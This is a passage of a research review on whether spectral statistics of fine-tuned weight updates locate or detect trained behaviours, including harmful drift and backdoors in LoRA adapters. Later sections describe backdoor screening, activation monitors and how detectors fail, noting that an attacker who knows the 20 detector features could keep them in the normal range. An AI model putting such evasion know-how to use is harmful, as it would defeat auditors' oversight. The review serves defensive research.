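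The MedGemma results are less clear. Random parts with as many parameters as the MLPs did better than the MLPs, but they probably contained more energy, since a random 83 per cent of the parameters should hold about 83 per cent of the energy and the MLPs hold only 65 per cent. Random parts with the same energy as the MLPs did worse, recovering 56 per cent compared with 70 per cent for the MLPs. The standard deviation across draws was 10 points, so this is weak evidence that energy in the MLPs contributed more to medical knowledge than the same energy elsewhere.

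Undoing parts of the update gives a different comparison. In MedGemma, attention holds 35 per cent of the energy. Undoing the attention update removed 28 per cent of the gain and undoing the MLP update removed 62 per cent, so attention accounts for 31 per cent of the two losses combined, close to its share of the energy. In HuatuoGPT, attention accounts for 32 per cent of the losses but holds only 12 per cent of the energy. Ranking the two components by energy gives the right order in both models, but their shares of the energy roughly match their shares of the losses only in MedGemma. The correct order in two models is weak evidence because there are only two components to rank.

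*Beyond Endpoint Gains* also tests each kind of matrix separately in HuatuoGPT and gives the effective rank of the three MLP updates. This makes it possible to set a rank measure beside a causal effect, if only for three items:

| MLP matrix | Share of energy | Mean effective rank | Gain recovered alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 30.6% | 1,471 | 37% |
| Up | 29.0% | 1,354 | 44% |
| Down | 28.2% | 1,742 | 51% |

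Ranking the matrices by energy gives the exact reverse of ranking them by recovery. The down matrix has the highest effective rank, so the most diffuse update had the largest effect. We would expect the opposite if a low rank marked a targeted change. These comparisons are weak evidence, because three items fall into any given order one time in six by chance, and the gap between the gate and down matrices is about 12 questions out of 1,810.

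The same tests show how far two causal rankings can differ. Ranked by recovery, the seven kinds of matrix are down, up, gate, output, value, query, key. Undoing one kind at a time caused the largest loss for the output matrices and none for the up matrices. The two orders have a rank correlation of about −0.65. The losses were at most eight questions, so the second order is mostly noise, but the tests still do not agree.

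Lee and colleagues found a similar split by depth in another medical model, UltraMedical, whose parent is Llama 3.1 8B. Copying layers 13 to 18 from the medical model into its parent raised accuracy on medical questions from 63.2 to 69.6 per cent, about two thirds of the way to the medical model's 73.0. Copying the parent's versions of those layers into the medical model did not measurably reduce accuracy. A spectral profile that ranked these six layers highest would therefore match the test of sufficiency but not the test of necessity.

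### Similar norms, different behaviour

The previous studies compare parts of a finished update. In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) instead restricted training to different sets of weights and compared the results. They used LoRA, froze the thin matrix A at random values, and trained only a small number of entries in B, usually 10,000 to 100,000 across the whole model. They picked these entries either at random or with a gradient-based score.

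One version of the score averages the gradient of the loss with respect to each entry over a few dozen examples, then takes the absolute value. An entry scores highly if its gradient is large and has the same sign on most examples. The calculation takes less than ten seconds on one GPU.

For supervised fine-tuning, the choice of entries hardly mattered. For reinforcement learning, it made a huge difference in models without instruction tuning:

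| Training and test | Before training | Random entries | Chosen entries | Ordinary LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, Qwen2.5-1.5B, seven benchmarks | 53.0% | 61.6% | 61.9% | 62.4% |
| Reinforcement, Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 9.5% | 9.8% | 64.2% | 62.8% |
| Reinforcement, Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 53.6% | 55.2% | 74.8% | 74.6% |

Sehanobish and Lovering then compared the size of each reinforcement-learning update with its effect on the model's 25 most likely next tokens. The random updates had similar norms to the others but barely changed the predicted tokens. Under reinforcement learning, the chosen entries moved 1.4 to 2.1 times as far as random ones, but that difference seems too small to explain scores of 64.2 and 9.8 per cent.

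They attribute the result to how consistently training pushes each weight. In supervised fine-tuning of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, gradients from different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.76, so most weights kept moving in a useful direction. In reinforcement learning the similarity was 0.04, so most weights wandered back and forth but still ended up some distance from where they started. The norm of an update therefore includes movement that did not contribute to the behaviour, and how much it includes depends on the kind of training. Energy profiles may be more trustworthy for supervised fine-tunes than for models trained by reinforcement learning, though these experiments do not test that directly.

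The study also found that the weights changed mostly in different layers from those where the effect was largest. Between 70 and 98 per cent of the entries chosen by gradient were in the first five layers, but when Sehanobish and Lovering read off the model's provisional predictions at each depth, the largest changes were in the later layers. Analysing the weights and analysing the activations would therefore point to opposite ends of the network, much as in the experiments of Sun and colleagues and of Laubrock.

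These results concern where training works, which may differ from where a finished update has its effect. Sehanobish and Lovering addressed this with a second experiment on ordinary LoRA updates, in which training could change every entry of B. They deleted entries in order of average squared gradient and measured accuracy after each step. Accuracy fell faster than when they deleted entries at random, in all four combinations of model and task. The largest drop was 12.2 points, in a model that had gained 21.6 points from LoRA.

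A gradient-based score that takes little compute helps to locate a fine-tuned ability. It needs examples of the task, which an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour does not have. But when examples are available, there is little reason to use the norm of the update instead.

### Where size and effect agree

In 2019 Zhang, Bengio and Singer trained image classifiers and then reset one layer at a time to the values it had before training. Resetting some layers (the critical ones) ruined the network, while resetting others (the robust ones) did no harm. They found no obvious correlation between how robust a layer was and how far its weights had moved during training. They concluded that norms and parameter counts are too coarse to explain how well deep networks generalise.

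Even so, we should expect some agreement at the bottom of the ranking, because an update close to zero rarely has much effect. In the code models, layers 0 and 1 had the least energy and lay in a part of the network with almost no effect. But layers 2 to 15 had ordinary energy and almost no effect either. So we can treat a small update as decent evidence that a layer is unimportant, but we shouldn't rely on a large one to show that a layer is important.

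Zhao and colleagues found another kind of agreement, between changes in weights and changes in activations. Both were largest near the top of the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo2. The activations of the original and fine-tuned models stayed nearly identical up to about layer 56 of 64, with a similarity score above 0.98, which then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. The average activation shifted by less than 1 in most layers and by more than 12 in the last one.

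However, neither profile is a causal test, and both tend to rise towards the output after ordinary fine-tuning, whatever the model has learned. Zhao and colleagues got worse results when they confined LoRA to the top or bottom fifth of the layers than when they used the middle layers. Their measure of weight change covers only the attention matrices, and they do not divide it by the size of the original weights, so layers with large weights can appear to have changed more.

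The update to Kshirsagar's chess model seems well suited to a spectral reading. The down matrix of layer 19 changed more than any other, and one direction holds 89 per cent of its update's energy. Reinforcement learning raised the share of legal moves from 48 to 61 per cent, and this concentrated update may seem connected to the gain.

Kshirsagar's causal experiments test the model's silent reasoning rather than individual layers. The model reasons silently by feeding vectors back to itself in place of written words. Replacing these vectors with a fixed vector or with noise left its play unchanged, both before and after reinforcement learning. Kshirsagar infers that much of the improvement is in the weights and does not depend on what the silent reasoning contains. That is reasonable for the update as a whole, but it gives no reason to single out layer 19. A first test of that layer would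 need only two hybrid models, one with only that matrix's update and one with everything except that update. Since one direction holds nearly all of the matrix's energy, a third hybrid could keep only that direction.

### Stable rank and entropy are nearly untested

Almost all of these comparisons concern the size of an update. None of these studies ranks a model's layers by stable rank, effective rank or singular value entropy and compares that ranking with the causal effects of the layers' updates. The comparison of three MLP matrices in HuatuoGPT comes closest, but it compares types of matrix rather than layers.

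Rank might still pick out a small but concentrated update, like the one in layer 4 of the harbour model, even though size has a poor record. But any correlation between rank and causal effect is likely to be weak. In Altaf's instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, average stable rank varied by only about 13 per cent between the highest and lowest quarters of the network. Causal effects in the code models ranged from almost nothing in 32 layers to half of the total in 8. If other models are similar, a rank profile would have to predict large differences in effect from small differences in concentration, which also depend on the training length, the optimiser and the model's default profile.

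Researchers could readily test this directly. They would rank the layers of a 32-layer model by recovery and by necessity, and calculate stable rank separately for each kind of matrix. They would then subtract the average profile of other fine-tunes of the same model and correlate what remains with each causal ranking. One fine-tuned model would not be enough, because if the 32 layers count as only about 7 independent ones, unrelated profiles will often correlate at 0.4 by chance. Averaging over a dozen fine-tunes with different behaviours would reduce the chance variation to about 0.12, enough to detect an average correlation of about 0.25. The experiment should also include energy and a gradient score, because stable rank is worth using only if it adds information to them.

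A researcher could also test the statistic on a behaviour planted in a known layer, by training a rare behaviour into that layer while the others stay frozen, then fine-tuning the whole model on ordinary conversations. Grafting would show whether the behaviour still depended on that layer. If that layer also stood out in a spectral profile of the combined update, and the same held for behaviours planted at many depths, this would be evidence that the statistic can locate a behaviour among the other changes from fine-tuning.

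## Can spectral statistics reveal what a model was trained to do?

An auditor may only want to know whether someone trained a certain behaviour into a model, which is easier than finding where in the network the behaviour is. A detector only needs some feature of the weights that differs between models with the behaviour and models without it, and that feature need not be in the weights that produce the behaviour. Researchers have built detectors from the same statistics that make up layer profiles. Some of these detectors make no errors in their tests, but the features they rely on still may not show where the behaviour is.

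Most of these studies report an AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen model with the behaviour than to a randomly chosen model without it. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect detector gives 1, and a detector that always ranks the two backwards gives 0.

### Telling training objectives apart

*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) compared 38 adapters, which are LoRA updates saved as separate files, for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each adapter changes the query and value matrices in all 28 layers. Ten were healthy adapters from supervised fine-tuning. Fourteen came from preference training, which teaches a model to favour one of two replies. Eight of these had become less harmless and six less helpful. Ten more came from a method without gradient training, and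 four were left over from an earlier trial.

For each matrix, Paul calculated the size of the update (its norm and largest singular values), its shape (stable rank, singular value entropy and effective rank) and its direction. The direction features measure how closely the update's strongest output directions match those of an average healthy adapter. Paul then trained a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of these features, on about 70 per cent of the adapters and used it to score the rest.

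The classifier separated healthy from drifted adapters with an AUC of 1.00. It also separated every pair of groups perfectly, including the less harmless adapters from the less helpful ones, whose training differed only in the data. Within each group, adapters with more training got higher drift scores, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 1.00.

These results are weaker than they look because the test sets were tiny. The test for distinguishing less harmless adapters from less helpful ones used only five adapters, and a random score would perfectly separate three adapters from two one time in ten. In the comparison with healthy adapters, all the healthy adapters had supervised training and none of the drifted ones did, so the classifier may have detected the training method rather than the drift. The healthy adapters also had different random seeds, while the preference-trained ones shared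 a seed.

Singular values probably contributed little, since the direction features had on average ten times the weight of the shape features and thirty times that of the size features. The evidence on shape alone is confusing. Paul added the direction features because a pilot had supposedly shown that size and shape could not identify the objective, but in the pilot results the shape features perfectly separated four adapters from the other two. That would happen by chance one time in 15, and there is no result for shape alone on the full set.

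Paul also used every entry of every matrix to find the main axis along which the preference-trained updates differed. This axis accounted for 21 per cent of the variation, separated the two objectives perfectly and was unrelated to the length of training. This is better evidence that the weights contain information about what a model was trained on, but the calculation uses the singular directions, which stable rank and entropy discard.

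### Does the score track harmful behaviour?

Paul gave each model 330 harmful requests and used a safety classifier to judge the replies. On average, the healthy models complied with 11 per cent of the requests, the less helpful ones with 15 per cent and the less harmless ones with 27 per cent. Across these 24 adapters, the rank correlation between drift score and compliance was 0.72.

A classifier that only sorts adapters into two groups could produce this correlation. The healthy adapters scored near 0.001 and the drifted ones near 0.999. If all fourteen drifted adapters complied more often than all ten healthy ones, and the score ordered adapters at random within each group, the expected rank correlation would be 0.73. Paul agrees that the correlation mainly reflects the boundary between the groups rather than degrees of harm.

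Among the less harmless adapters alone, the update's norm had a rank correlation of about 0.99 with compliance. But both rose with the number of training steps, so the norm may only reflect how long training lasted. The norms of the less helpful adapters also grew with training, without a clear rise in compliance. An auditor would therefore have to know what the training taught before using the norm to estimate harm.

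The detector failed on the adapters made without gradient training, giving every one of them a lower drift score than every preference-trained adapter (AUC 0.00). These adapters had left the model unable to write coherent text, so the detector ranked broken models as less drifted than working ones. Paul cautions that the damage may explain the result, and that a working adapter from another method might score differently.

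### Recognising a dataset or recognising a kind of training

A detector that recognises a particular dataset can easily be mistaken for one that recognises a kind of training. Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, tested these two abilities separately with 36 adapters for one small model, covering 18 public datasets from five domains: medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and stories. The 48 weight features included a profile of the update's norm across layers and the average pattern of its eight largest singular values.

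When the classifier's training data included an adapter trained on the same dataset, it identified the dataset correctly every time, even if the new adapter was trained on a fresh sample of that dataset. When the dataset was new, the classifier identified the domain correctly 42 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. The more cautious of two confidence intervals ran from 19 to 64 per cent, so the result could be chance. Features from the model's activations gave 61 per cent accuracy and features from its replies to neutral prompts gave 64 per cent, so an auditor who could run the model would learn more by running it.

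The weight features also changed with LoRA's rank. A classifier trained on rank-16 adapters labelled all five rank-64 adapters as medical, although only one was.

This could also explain how the classifier distinguished less harmless adapters from less helpful ones. Paul lists 200 training examples and a single seed for all the preference-trained adapters, so those in each group probably learned from the same conversations. A random split would then put adapters trained on the same conversations in both the training and test sets, and the classifier could succeed by detecting which set of conversations each adapter was trained on. Rane found this problem in a pilot, where 100 per cent accuracy came entirely from recognising datasets.

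Rane suspects that the weight features did poorly because they leave out the singular directions. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) converted each LoRA update to a standard form that includes these directions and trained a transformer to read the result. The transformer could predict an adapter's attributes and performance without running the model. Weights can therefore reveal more than their spectral statistics do.

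### Screening for backdoors

Spectral statistics have worked best for screening adapters for backdoors. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues describe each adapter by 20 numbers, five for each of the four attention matrices in one layer. Four of the five come from the singular values: the largest one, its share of their sum, their norm and their entropy. The fifth, kurtosis, measures how much a few extreme values dominate the matrix's entries. A detector based on these numbers correctly classified all 50 backdoored and all 50 harmless test adapters in each of three model families.

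The best feature differed by model. Averaged over the four matrices, it was the share of the largest singular value in Qwen (AUC 0.83), kurtosis in Llama (0.98) and entropy in Gemma (0.82). The norm and the largest singular value did worst, with AUCs of 0.57 to 0.65.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found nearly the reverse in adapters that covered all seven kinds of matrix in every layer. The best feature, how much the size of the update varied from matrix to matrix, perfectly separated 30 backdoored adapters from four clean ones in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Most measures of spectral concentration performed close to chance, although the entropy of the MLP updates reached 0.92. Together, the two studies don't support a general rule that backdoors show up as concentrated updates.

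The separation in Lelle's study was perfect but narrow, with the lowest backdoored value only 1 per cent above the highest clean one. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the same feature's AUC fell to 0.65 because random seeds now made more difference than the backdoor did. The threshold also failed when LoRA's rank changed in the smaller model, missing every backdoor at rank 8 and flagging every clean adapter at rank 32, though setting a new threshold for each rank solved this.

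Khilar quotes a similar conclusion from TrojAI, a US research programme on backdoor detection. It found that weight analysis "performs best on smaller models when reference sets are available" and gets much worse on large, complex ones.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which compares modified models with trusted originals, reports weight anomalies even in a harmless fine-tune used as a control. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues included many kinds of harmless adapter, which makes their result more convincing. But they assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector. Because it uses 20 known numbers, an attacker who did know about it could try to keep those numbers within the normal range.

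### Using singular directions to monitor a model

Zhong and Raghunathan use the strongest singular directions to monitor a model while it runs. For each layer, they take the 20 strongest output directions of the updates to the attention output matrix and the MLP down matrix. They use the singular values only to choose these directions. They then run the model on ordinary conversations and record the range of cosine similarities between its activations and each direction. The monitor flags any later prompt that produces a value outside that range.

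The monitor was tested on nine combinations of training method and trigger type. In eight of them, it flagged at least 93 per cent of the completions in which the backdoor was used, and in the ninth it flagged 67 per cent. It flagged fewer than 1 per cent of ordinary inputs. For three models trained to forget a topic, it flagged between 36 and 95 per cent of completions about that topic.

The most informative direction was not always the strongest. In one backdoored model, the direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it was the twelfth strongest in the update to layer 4's attention output weights, so truncating the update to rank one would have deleted that direction.

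A direction can be useful for detecting a behaviour without controlling it. The monitor flagged 91 per cent of completions about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books. Yet when Zhong and Raghunathan removed the flagged directions from the activations, the model still gave false answers, such as naming the wrong author. The same intervention worked much better on a model trained to forget hazardous knowledge, restoring about three quarters of the score it had lost on a biology test.

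*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that this monitor scores inputs, so it can't screen a model that nobody has run. The paper instead translates the four strongest output directions of each matrix into tokens, to see which words the update promotes. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tried something similar in Llama. In the most strongly backdoored adapters, the word the backdoor was meant to produce ranked fifth on average among the tokens promoted by the strongest direction, but in the weakest adapters it was usually missing from the top 20.

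An auditor can also use the directions to look for unknown training goals. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three instruction-tuned models and had a language model describe the conversations that scored highest and lowest on each direction. The descriptions mentioned emoji for 26 of Qwen's directions, two of Llama's and one of OLMo's. Qwen also used emoji in half of 50 test replies, compared with 26 per cent for OLMo and 6 per cent for Llama. Political content made up 2 to 4 per cent of a sample of OLMo's training data, but no direction's description mentioned politics. Failing to find a direction for a topic is therefore only weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on it.

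### Matched controls

Altaf tested whether instruction tuning leaves a distinctive mark on the weight updates, using the two small models described earlier and the same number of training tokens for each kind of data. The table shows the average stable rank as a share of the maximum.

| Training data | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.097 | 0.025 |
| Wikipedia | 0.093 | 0.020 |
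| Python code | 0.094 | 0.034 |
| Wikipedia with scrambled word order | 0.042 | 0.009 |
| Preferences with real labels | 0.053 | not tested |
| Preferences with half the labels swapped | 0.055 | not tested |
| Noise | 0.436 | 0.354 |

In Qwen, training on instructions, Wikipedia or code gave nearly the same stable rank, and the differences could be due to chance. In SmolLM2, the data did affect stable rank. Code and Wikipedia differed by 0.014, while repeating a run with another seed and data sample changed its value by at most 0.0003. But the value for instructions fell between the other two, so stable rank alone can't identify a model as instruction-tuned.

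The preference runs are a stricter test. Altaf trained the instruction-tuned Qwen model on 10,000 pairs of replies, then repeated the training after swapping the preferred and rejected replies in a random half of the pairs. The second run used the same text but gave the model no consistent preference to learn. On new pairs, the first model favoured the better reply 65 per cent of the time and the second 51 per cent, which is about chance. The two weight updates had the same norm and almost the same stable rank.

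Their strongest directions were hardly different either. Altaf measured how much the 16 strongest output directions of two updates overlapped, on a scale where identical sets score 1 and random ones score 0.02 to 0.04. The overlap was 0.27 between the runs with real and swapped labels, and 0.28 between two runs with real labels. Most of the update seems to come from the text and the training process, and very little from the preferences. This may not hold for stronger preference training, since the model learned the preferences only modestly well. The runs with real and swapped labels also had the same labels on half of the pairs.

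Spectral statistics may not reveal what a model was trained to do, because they cannot distinguish a weight update from its reverse. If someone trains two copies of a model on the same pairs but with opposite preferences, the first training step changes the weights by ΔW in one copy and −ΔW in the other. The copies may diverge in other ways as training continues.

Training on scrambled text gave the most concentrated updates. Altaf shuffled the words within each Wikipedia document, which left little to learn beyond how common each word is. A single direction held 9 per cent of the update's energy in Qwen and 21 per cent in SmolLM2. The strongest directions after instruction tuning and code training also lined up with word frequency in late layers, so the promotion of common words may not explain why scrambled text gave more concentrated updates. The cause is unknown, and Altaf did not repeat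 these runs with a second seed. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a low stable rank indicates a well-defined new behaviour.

### Can both sets of results be right?

The two studies can both be right because they test different things. Altaf compared averages over all of a model's matrices, whereas Paul's classifier had separate features for each matrix, including directions. In an early trial by Paul, the average norm, stable rank and effective rank were within 4 per cent of their healthy values after 600 steps of preference training, but a classifier using each layer's values still distinguished the adapters. Altaf did not test such a classifier. Altaf also used full fine-tuning on models of at most half a billion parameters, while Paul used LoRA on a model of three billion.

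Altaf's results on directions also fit the idea that training data leaves an identifiable pattern in the weight update. In SmolLM2, the strongest directions overlapped by 0.34 to 0.51 between runs on the same kind of data, and by 0.12 to 0.13 between runs on different kinds. The gap was smaller in Qwen, where the overlap was 0.26 to 0.32 for the same kind of data and 0.20 to 0.22 for different kinds.

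Good evidence shows that weight updates contain information about the training data, and that their directions contain more of it than their singular values do. The evidence that spectral statistics reveal the training objective is much weaker. The swapped-label experiment shows that an update can look almost the same whether or not the model learned the preference. To settle the question, researchers could train many adapters on the same conversations, some with real preferences and some with swapped ones, then test the classifier on adapters trained on new conversations.

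### Do query and value matrices have different roles?

Paul goes beyond detection in one respect, by concluding that the query matrices show that a model has drifted and the value matrices show what kind of drift it is. The claim comes from training the classifier on one kind of matrix at a time:

| Features from | Healthy or drifted (AUC) | Less harmless or less helpful (AUC) | 95 per cent interval for the second task |
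|---|---|---|---|
| Query matrices | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 to 1.00 |
| Value matrices | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.25 to 1.00 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 to 1.00 |

On the first task, detection worked as well with the value matrices as with the query matrices, so that result is no reason to attribute detection to the query matrices specifically. The value matrices had been at chance on this task in the early trial, but that difference from the query matrices did not last.

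The second task had only five test adapters. With three adapters of one kind and two of the other, an AUC of 0.83 means the classifier ordered five of the six pairs correctly. Using the query matrices, it ordered three correctly. The proposed division of labour therefore rests on a difference of two pairs, and random scores would give an AUC of 0.83 or higher one time in five. Paul acknowledges that the wide intervals limit confidence in the exact values, but still treats the pattern as a finding.

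Testing more adapters could show that the difference is real, but it would still only show which matrices help a classifier tell the groups apart. To find out which matrices make a model comply with harmful requests, a researcher would have to undo the query and value updates separately and measure compliance after each change.

### Why a useful clue need not be the cause

A classifier relies most on features that differ consistently between two groups of models, even if those features barely affect behaviour. In the harbour example, suppose an auditor has many fine-tunes with the rhyming and many without it. In layer 4, which causes the rhymes, the norm of the update averages 1.5 with rhyming and 1.0 without, but it varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.5. In layer 21, which produces the lists, the norm rises from 3.00 to 3.03 because the rhyming data happens to contain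 slightly longer lists, and its standard deviation is 0.01. If the norms are normally distributed, the norm in layer 21 separates the two groups with an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.76 for layer 4. The classifier would therefore rely mostly on layer 21, although undoing that layer's update would leave the rhymes intact.

A behaviour can also be detectable in every layer. Paul trained simple classifiers on each layer's activations, and all of them identified the training objective perfectly. In the early trial, weight features from every depth were about equally useful. Neither result is a reason to single out a layer.

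Experimenters sometimes choose which layers training can change. In the main experiment of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, LoRA changed only the attention matrices of layer 21, so the detector could not have found the backdoor anywhere else. They chose this layer after finding that backdoors were easier to detect when LoRA changed late layers. This finding helps in designing a detector but doesn't show where a backdoor would form if training could change every layer.

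Lelle did something unusual by comparing the signals a detector uses with a causal test. Backdoored adapters had larger updates than clean ones, by 2.9 per cent in the gate matrices, 1.9 per cent in the down matrices and 0.4 per cent in the value matrices. In an earlier version of the paper, Lelle had inferred from these differences that the backdoor ran through the gate matrices. To check, Lelle took 30 prompts containing the trigger and patched a clean model's activations into a backdoored one, for one kind of matrix and four neighbouring layers at a time.

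| Matrix | Growth of update | Lowest backdoor success after patching | Groups of layers that cut success below 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 2.9% | 10% | 6 of 25 |
| Down | 1.9% | 3% | 13 of 25 |
| Value | 0.4% | 47% | 0 of 25 |

Without patching, the backdoor succeeded on 73 per cent of these prompts. The size of the updates correctly suggested that the MLP mattered more than the value matrices. Within the MLP, however, the gate matrices had grown most, but patching the down matrices had a larger effect. Lelle therefore dropped the claim about the gate matrices and concluded that the backdoor depends on the MLPs in the middle and late layers.

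Patching a down matrix's output also replaces whatever the gate and up matrices contributed, so we would expect a larger effect even if the down matrix's own update did nothing. The experiment used only one backdoored adapter. Undoing the updates to the gate, up and down matrices one kind at a time, across several adapters, would show which of these updates the backdoor depends on.
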